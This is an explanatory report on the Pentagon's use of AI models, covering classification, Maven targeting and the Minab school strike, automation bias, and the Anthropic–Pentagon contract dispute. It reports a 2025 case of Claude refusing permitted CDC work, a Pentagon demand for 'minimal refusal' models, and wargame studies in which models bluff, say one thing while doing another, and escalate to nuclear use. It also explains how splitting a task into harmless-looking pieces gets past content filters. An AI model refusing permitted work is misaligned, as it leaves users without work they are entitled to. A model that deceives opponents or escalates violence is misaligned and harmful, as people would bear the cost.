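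Classification involves two kinds of decision. First, a designated official decides that certain information, such as the range of a new radar, needs protection, and at what level. Hundreds of officials have the authority to make these original classification decisions. Other staff then apply the decision whenever they write a document that mentions the radar's range. Software could help greatly with this second task, which is largely matching text against existing rules, while the first requires judging what an enemy could do with the information.

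Under Feinberg's memo, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions if the trial succeeds. That could mean a database in which officials record their decisions and software looks them up, or it could mean that the software makes some of the decisions, with or without an official's approval. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models it would use.

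The case for automation is strong. An August notice to industry described outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that over-classification is a problem. When staff classify a document too highly, an allied unit that needs it may get it late or never. The public also loses access to records it could safely see.

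Marking a document too low can reveal a plan or a weapon's weakness. The department can correct an over-classified document later, but it can't undo a release. Automation also raises the number of decisions. If software reviewed the whole backlog and wrongly released one page in a thousand, 140,000 pages would get out. Most would probably be harmless, because the vast majority of information is not very sensitive, according to Wallin. But he also warned that an adversary can piece together a secret from several documents that are each harmless alone. A system that judges one page at a time would miss that risk.

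A single accuracy score would therefore be a poor test of ACME. The department would need to count wrongful releases and needless restrictions separately, weigh them by the harm they cause, and compare both with human reviewers' results on the same documents. Past markings would be a bad standard for correct answers, because if officials have habitually over-classified, a model that always agrees with them repeats their mistakes.

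### The evidence on productivity

No public study appears to have measured whether GenAI.mil makes its users more productive. Most of the evidence is examples that officials chose because they went well. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, asked a short-staffed team to generate a report for Congress with the portal, and the team told him it was the best one they had written in five years. Rogelberg noted in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026) that Glassman did not identify the report. The team was also judging its own work, and giving that judgment to a superior who had asked it to use the tool.

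Even if Michael's example is accurate, it concerns a small part of the department's work. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. If AI saved 195 hours on every report, the total would be 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time employees in a department of more than three million people. Large gains would have to come from many other tasks, and officials have not published comparable estimates for those.

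The Army made a bolder claim for an earlier tool. *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, which the tool itself wrote according to the headline, credits it with saving 50,000 hours, "or 5.7 years." That conversion assumes someone working 24 hours a day. At normal working hours, the figure would be about 24 years.

The Navy's AI Efficiency Challenge, launched in March 2026, uses a better method. Units time a routine task without AI and then with it, check the quality of the result and log the figures in a central portal, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*. Timing the old method first matters because people remember tedious work as longer than it was. But the challenge is also a contest with a scoreboard, and it rewards the largest savings, so units have little reason to enter tasks on which AI wasted time. The Navy will therefore learn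 where AI can help, but not how often it does.

Auditors have mostly examined how the department manages AI, rather than how staff use it or whether it helps them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that the CDAO lacked clear roles for its forum on responsible AI and had unmet workforce needs. It counted 378 AI use cases across the department as of February, far fewer than the agents that staff had built by April, so the official count evidently leaves out most of what individuals make for themselves. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reported that agencies did not regularly collect and share lessons from buying AI. GAO also noted, in a review of generative AI, that the Defense Department is exempt from filing the inventories of AI uses required of other agencies. In June, the department's inspector general began checking the status of earlier AI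 recommendations, according to the DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), but the evaluation's stated aim does not include measuring whether the tools save time.

Researchers have better evidence from civilian workplaces. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of AI and skill, summarizes several experiments. ChatGPT made people more productive at professional writing, and an AI assistant helped call-center workers, especially novices. Programmers with an AI coding assistant finished one task 55.8% faster than those without it. But consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without AI. Current models can do far more than GPT-4, so they fail at different tasks, but users may still trust a fluent answer to a question the model cannot handle.

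These results make it likely that GenAI.mil saves time on routine drafting. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because researchers often measure speed or volume. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Nine measured the time to finish a task, and the others counted code submissions or lines of code. A programmer can do well on any of these measures with code that later fails.

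The Pentagon's task force cannot reach every unit at once, so the Pentagon could run a better study at modest cost by choosing the order by lottery. Researchers could then compare units that already had expert help with similar units still waiting for it. They would count all the time a task takes, including the time to check and correct the model's draft. Reviewers who did not know which drafts involved AI would grade them and record serious errors separately from trivial ones. The researchers would also measure how much time the work takes its next reader, because a report written in five hours saves no time overall if a congressional aide spends an extra week finding its incorrect figures.

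## What is known about AI models in targeting and decisions to use force?

The Pentagon's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, has run on several commercial language models, first Claude and more recently ChatGPT and Grok. Officials have spoken openly about Maven's role in the war with Iran but have said little about the language models inside it. Public evidence does not establish what a model contributed to any particular strike, including the one that killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

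### From sensor data to a strike

The department began Project Maven in 2017 to get software that could pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because drones were recording more than analysts could watch. Maven now covers most of the process that leads to a strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

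Suppose a satellite photographs a valley with a missile launcher in it. An image-recognition program, trained on many labeled pictures, draws a box around a shape and scores how strongly it resembles a launcher. Maven puts the detection on a map with radar tracks, intercepted signals and older reports about the same place. If an officer accepts the detection as a possible target, it moves through columns on a screen representing stages of review and rules of engagement. The software then ranks ways to attack the target, each with an aircraft, drone or missile and a matching weapon, and the officer picks one. Depending on who is using the system, the plan then goes to another officer for approval or directly to execution.

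A language model is most useful where the work involves text. The table shows where one could be used in this process, whether or not the Pentagon has used one there.

| Step | What usually does the work | What a language model could add |
|---|---|---|
| Collect images, signals and reports | Sensors and databases | Translations and summaries |
| Find objects in images | Image-recognition software | Little, though newer models can describe a picture |
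| Compare a find with existing files | Database searches and maps | Relevant passages from long reports, and contradictions between them |
| Propose and rank targets | Analysts and scoring rules | A suggested order, with reasons |
| Choose a weapon | Software that compares range, effect and availability | A draft strike package, the file that describes the target and the planned attack |
| Review and approve | Officers, lawyers and intelligence staff | A summary for the reviewer |
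| Assess the damage | Analysts and image comparison | A draft report |

A language model's errors can be harder for a reviewer to spot than an image-recognition program's. A reviewer can check the picture to see whether the program has mistaken a bus for a launcher. But if a language model summarizes a ten-page file and omits the sentence that gives the file's date, the summary still reads smoothly, with no visible gap. To find the error, the reviewer would have to open the original file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

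Accounts of Claude's role in this process conflict. A New York Times article, reprinted by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. By contrast, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

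Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If a model reads 500 reports and flags 40 places that deserve a closer look, its developer can fairly say it found points of interest, while an officer who then strikes 30 of those places might say it suggested targets. Anthropic also has an obvious reason to prefer the milder description.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026. Reports soon followed that Pentagon leaders had used Anthropic's tools, including Claude, to plan the mission, as Defense One (2026) later noted. Those reports are thin evidence about what Claude did. It could have translated intercepted calls, summarized files on Maduro's guards or compared possible routes, or it could have only helped edit a briefing.

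Michael's court statement about an Anthropic executive's questions suggests that the department had used Claude in at least one operation, but it doesn't describe what Claude did. Even a full account of Claude's part in Venezuela would be a poor guide to how the military uses a model in an air campaign. Planners can spend weeks checking a single location for a raid to seize one man, but an air campaign can involve striking hundreds of targets in a day.

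### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump's order against Anthropic. They struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In an opinion article, Hudson attributes almost all of 13,500 US strikes to Maven. In March, during the campaign, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record," a status meant to secure long-term funding and spread the software across the military.

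There is strong evidence that AI helped run this campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. According to Defense One, the Washington Post reported that AI tools were helping to pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess damage. Neither account distinguishes the language models from the rest of the software.

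Cooper's argument for speed is serious. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, so a staff that needs an hour to approve a strike will hit an empty field, and the missile may already have killed people somewhere else. But most buildings don't move, so taking an extra hour to check one usually does much less harm.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in late November. Feldstein's criticism is of the strategy more than the software, and former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely done what their designers intended.

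### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media gave a total of 168, and some early reports gave 175.

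The evidence that the missile was American is much better than the evidence about why it hit a school. A Tomahawk hit the school, and only the United States fired Tomahawks in this war. Shalev reports that Cooper acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) reports that the fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council in 2022 found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A criminal court would require stronger proof. The Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame.

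**Outdated intelligence.** The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound, and US databases still labeled it as an IRGC facility. By the time of the strike it had its own walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above. Bloomberg found that some analysts had noticed these changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database, according to a summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Other buildings on the same block were a lawful target because the IRGC's navy used them, as Just Security explains. The Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, so a naval site's file could plausibly have gone years without an update.

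Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency," had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. The Decoder relays a somewhat different account from the Los Angeles Times, in which an analyst had written a note about changes at the site years earlier, but staff missed it because their computer systems did not share information.

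Both accounts may be true, since a planner can see a general alert about old files but not the note about a school. They suggest different remedies, though. Better connections between databases would have gotten the note to planners, but they would not help a planner who sees a warning and decides there is no time to act on it.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm also did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Hegseth had drastically cut back the Pentagon office that Congress created for this work, NPR reported in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

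**Over-reliance on AI.** The most detailed claim about AI also comes from Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, they said Maven included the school's site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

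Other sources, including Semafor's, blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. Bloomberg's account is probably better informed, because it came six months later from people involved in the review. But all these sources are anonymous, and some may want to protect a colleague, a budget or a supplier.

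The two explanations can also both be true. Somebody failed to update a record, software turned it into a recommendation, and a person approved it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one on misidentified people in 2021 that killed ten civilians. The military could clearly make such mistakes without Maven, but Maven may have made this one more likely by presenting an outdated record to a hurried officer as a ready-made target.

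The public accounts do not establish what Claude did. Maven may have drawn the site directly from the database without using a language model. Claude may have summarized the file and repeated its false label, or it may have received a warning about the school and left it out. Only the last would ordinarily count as an error by the model. To determine which happened, investigators would need the prompts and answers from that day, if anyone kept them.

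Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven could still have recommended the school, because software can work as designed and still process a wrong record. Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). This is believable, since Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts. Amnesty International USA also quoted him as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude," but he could not have known that from Anthropic's own data either.

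The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike has moved slowly, at least in public. By March 11, a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. The military then opened a formal investigation, in which investigators would interview everyone from the planners to those who fired. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that House Democrats asked that month whether Maven had identified the school. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a new demand for the results. The Senate Armed Services Committee also approved a defense bill that would limit Hegseth's travel money until he released them.

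In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth for a release date by October 26. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published them.

### How long does a reviewer have?

The pace of the first day makes errors of this kind easier to understand. The following calculation is illustrative and does not describe how Central Command organized its staff.

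Striking 1,000 targets in a day means one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers split the targets and work around the clock, each has about 29 minutes per target. If 1% of the target records are out of date, about ten of the 1,000 targets would be wrong. If reviewers catch nine of them, one wrong strike would go ahead. At the same rates, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include 130 bad records and 13 wrong strikes.

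In twenty-nine minutes, a reviewer can compare a recent satellite photograph with an old one, if she has both and knows to compare them, but she does not have time to request a new photograph, wait for the satellite to pass and ask a specialist who uses the building. Reviewers also need time to eat and sleep, and they would sensibly spend longer on a building in a town than on a radar in the desert.

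Many targets are prepared long before a war starts, so a reviewer on the first day may only be confirming earlier work. Officials had developed possible targets in Iran over several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Early preparation gives staff more time to check targets, but the information can become outdated before an attack. For example, a careful review of the Minab site ten years ago could have been accurate at the time, and the file would still have been wrong in 2026.

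AI could help with this problem. Software can compare thousands of old and new images and flag those where a wall or a playground has appeared, a tedious job that people do badly when tired. It can also block any target whose file nobody has checked within a set period. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so "they don't get them." In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that only automates existing tasks can speed up such errors.

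### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other information shows that the advice is wrong. It can lead a person to act on a bad recommendation or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning.

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated aids, for decades. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed, volunteers who had it did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and some followed its advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

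In 2003, US Patriot air-defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That design made sense for heavy missile attacks, when a crew has only seconds to respond, but in this war friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

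Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a national security setting. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, or trusting machines too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were not targeting officers, but the result suggests that the basic AI training the Pentagon has just given tens of thousands of staff could make some of them more prone to this bias.

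The direct evidence of automation bias in the Iran war is what Bloomberg's sources said about overconfidence at Central Command. The Pentagon has not published how often officers rejected Maven's recommendations, which would be the most helpful figure. However, a low rejection rate could mean either that reviewers approved everything or that the recommendations were good.

The military could test how the software's recommendations affect human reviewers by adding a few deliberately bad files to an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch with and without the recommendation on the screen. It should also vary the time available, because rushed decisions can be disastrous even without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

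Saying that a human made the decision therefore does not fully answer the question of control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons concerns human judgment over the use of force. An officer who has 86 seconds, one recommendation and no reason to doubt it exercises very little judgment, but could exercise a great deal with half an hour, the original files and a commander who welcomes objections.

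### Crisis simulations

Researchers have also tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of eight simulated countries and found that the models tended to escalate. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario considerably affected the models' answers. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies several times.

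Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested the more recent models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint and attack. The choices ranged from total surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a full nuclear launch. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

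The models bluffed and reasoned at length about each other's intentions. None chose accommodation or withdrawal, even when losing badly, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to comply. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

Deadlines changed the results sharply. Claude won all its open-ended games against the other models but only a third of its games with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 went from no wins to winning 75%. The samples are small, since each model played only twelve games against the others. Claude's reversal against GPT-5.2, from 3–0 without a deadline to 0–3 with one, is based on six games.

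These experiments are weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. Each of Payne's games had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, so a model playing to win had reason to keep fighting. Wrong guesses also caused no real deaths. Payne argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

They are even weaker evidence about a staff tool, because a model inside Maven does not command a country. It might summarize reports about an opposing navy or list five options for an admiral, who can ignore them. The relevant danger is that the summary makes the navy look more hostile than the reports do, or that all five options involve force. Payne's experiment did not test for either.

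The effect of deadlines matters for staff work because planners mention deadlines constantly. If "we must decide by 0600" makes a model recommend harsher options, an officer could change its advice without meaning to. The Pentagon could test this directly, at very little cost compared with a single day of the Iran campaign. It could give several teams of officers the same reports, include a model's summary for only some of the teams, vary the stated deadline, and compare the options they send to their commander.

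### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. The target date for it to begin operating is October 1, 2027, set in a November 30 internal memo, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). Meanwhile, governments at the UN have agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons.

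A command for drones would not necessarily use frontier models. The largest models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a data center. An attack drone is more likely to find its target with a compact image-recognition program, a descendant of the software that Maven started with. A language model could still turn a commander's instructions into routes and tasks for hundreds of drones, or sort through the reports they send back.

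In that arrangement, an officer might approve a mission for the whole group of drones instead of reviewing each target. An outdated record could affect every drone that received it, and the officer would have to catch the error before launch.

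## What limits can a company place on military use?

A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, run software that blocks or flags them, or forbid a use in the contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was mainly about the contract. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on two uses, while the Pentagon wanted every supplier to allow any lawful use. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted versions of that term, and OpenAI has published enough of its wording to show how much its limits add to existing law.

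### Refusals, filters and contract terms

The consumer version of ChatGPT will not help rank targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Developers train such refusals into the weights, but the model can judge only the text it receives. It can't reliably tell whether a question about nerve agents comes from a poisoner or an Army doctor, so training it to refuse poisoners will sometimes keep it from helping doctors.

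A filter, or classifier, screens prompts or answers separately from the model, and its operator can set it to block a request or only record it. Filters have trouble with tasks split into pieces. An analyst who wants to track 10,000 people can ask for 10,000 short summaries, each of which may look harmless.

A contract can forbid using a model for a particular purpose, even if the work is spread across 10,000 summaries that each look harmless. But the supplier has to know about the use to enforce the ban, and Anthropic could not see what anyone asked Claude on the military's networks.

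By January 2026, Anthropic had relaxed its contract terms for military customers to allow foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the department worked under those bans for two years.

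### When a refusal hinders official work

The government used Claude's 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in its case against Anthropic, although the company had fixed the problem. At a hearing in July 2026, James Harlow of the Justice Department argued that a guardrail had stopped the agency from using Claude for something permitted. He said the Pentagon feared the same failure when lives were at risk, according to Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a live account of the hearing. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the commercial model.

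Her answer deals well with the suggestion of sabotage, but the example still supports a narrower worry that a developer can obstruct official work without meaning to, and that users may discover the problem only when they need an answer. A disease researcher can usually wait for a fix, but a crew trying to work out whether a leak is a chemical attack may not have time.

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that refuses fewer requests. A contract document obtained by The Intercept defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the final contract omits it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later wrote that the document was not final. A separate paper, signed by both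 sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI had accepted a contract with the same version number as the document.

The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it does not prove that OpenAI agreed. The denials do not rule out a model that refuses less but is described in other words, and the government redacted the matching section of the February 27 contract. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean a model that answers the Army doctor and still refuses other requests, but the document does not list the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

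### The January 9 strategy memo

Hegseth set the department's general policy in a strategy memo (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

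The memo does not define "any lawful use" or give the wording of the clause. It makes no exception for particular weapons or kinds of surveillance. The order concerns contracts, so it does not by itself require a model that never refuses. In the same paragraph, Hegseth barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity.

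Much of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told senior leaders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment," meaning model behavior that doesn't fully match what people intend. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. This makes department policy a weaker safeguard than law, and some of the suppliers' limits depend on that policy.

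### The negotiation with Anthropic

The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic months before the memo. In fall 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. The district court's statement of facts identifies the two restrictions the company kept, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but does not list the ones it dropped.

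Starting on December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language. In a January 15 email, Amodei explained that his proposals came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the department's expertise in running operations. The court found that the private exchanges stayed respectful, even as both sides took the argument to the press.

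Amodei published his reasons on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He considered current models too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he wrote that the department had not accepted.

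Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical. Anthropic had told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But his main argument was that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless facts into a full picture of a person's life, and can do so for a whole population. He thought this was incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Better models would therefore strengthen his case against surveillance, though they would weaken the one against autonomous weapons.

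Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses, and threatened to exclude the company or compel it to supply the model. Amodei refused a day before the deadline.

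Neither ban seems to have blocked any work at the time. Earlier in February, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that neither was connected to current operations, and Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Either side could therefore have conceded with little immediate loss. They were arguing over future uses and who would decide on them.

### The Pentagon's reasons

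Michael believed that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options, as Lazarus (2026) reported in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*. A president answers to voters, and Congress can forbid a weapon or cut off its funding, but nobody elected Amodei. Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was worrying for corporations to make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility, whether about targeting or the guardrails on a government's use of AI.

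Anthropic argues that it was declining to sell something, as any supplier may, and that the department was free to buy elsewhere. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. This argument is good in a market with several suppliers, but it was weaker in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model on the classified networks and Anthropic's refusal could work much like a veto.

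The Pentagon also argues that the law already sets limits. The Constitution, statutes and the law of armed conflict bind an officer whichever model she uses, and courts and Congress can interpret or change those rules. The department told OpenAI that it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Even if that is right, a contractual ban could add restrictions, because a company might define mass surveillance more broadly than the law does. An officer with models from four companies might also have to learn four definitions.

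Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. At the July hearing, Harlow argued that the department can take a rifle apart to check that it meets specifications but cannot inspect a model that way, so any new version could contain a hidden guardrail. In September the majority of a federal appeals court panel accepted that the department "reasonably feared" such manipulation, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

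This is a strong argument against secret limits in a model's training, but a weaker one against contract terms, which the customer can read before signing. A supplier that openly refuses to license a use at least warns its customer where problems will arise. The Pentagon replied that an open refusal is evidence of what the supplier might later do in secret.

### Did Anthropic want an approval role?

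In a March 2 memo, Michael accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role in the operational decision chain." He explained the accusation three weeks later in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their red lines.

According to AIChief, Heck, who joined the February 24 meeting, denied in her declaration that she or any other employee had asked for such a role during the negotiations. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The court described the proposed phone call as an offer to allow exceptions to that policy.

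These accounts may differ mostly in how they describe the same offer. Suppose more drones are approaching a ship than its crew can handle, and the captain wants Claude to choose and attack targets by itself. A flat ban would rule this out, but if Anthropic granted exceptions by phone, she could call and ask for one. Anthropic could fairly call that a looser rule, and Michael could fairly complain that a company official would be deciding mid-battle whether a captain may use her own equipment.

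"Operational decision chain" is still too broad a description, because Anthropic would have had no say in operations that did not involve the two banned uses. But if Michael described the offer accurately, it was a poor one, because whoever answered the phone would need to have a security clearance, understand the situation and have the authority to decide within minutes. The two sides could instead have written exceptions into the contract in advance, such as one for defending a ship against missiles and drones. Michael's account concerns the first day of a negotiation that lasted almost three months, so it does not show that Anthropic still wanted the phone call at the end.

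### What "lawful" leaves open

The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need.

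"Appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, time and type of target before launch, even if nobody approves each strike afterwards. The department could apply the directive strictly and conclude, as Amodei did, that a language model is too unreliable to fire a weapon. But its own officials would make that decision, and a later secretary could rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

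Surveillance law has a different kind of gap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. The case did not concern data that the government buys, such as the location records that phone apps collect and brokers sell to advertisers, government agencies and other customers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy such data. The agency did require staff to get special permission before searching the American part of the data, which it said it had granted five times in two and a half years.

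Government purchases of data are therefore only partly regulated. Executive Order 12333 and department rules restrict why intelligence staff may collect information about Americans and what they may do with it, but an agency's own lawyers usually apply those rules, without a judge. Amodei wrote that the government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He was a party to the dispute, but OpenAI later added a clause on purchased data, which supports his point. The clause would have had little purpose if the law had clearly forbidden the practice.

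### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until 2024, according to The Intercept. It signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026, and published some of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company described three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract itself allows use for "all lawful purposes" and then qualifies that permission.

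**Weapons.** The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." This restates rules the department must already follow. It may cover very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which a lawyer could argue is not the same as human control. The clause on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where existing rules require human approval.

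OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law," which lawyers would ordinarily take to mean the law in force when someone uses the model. The unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

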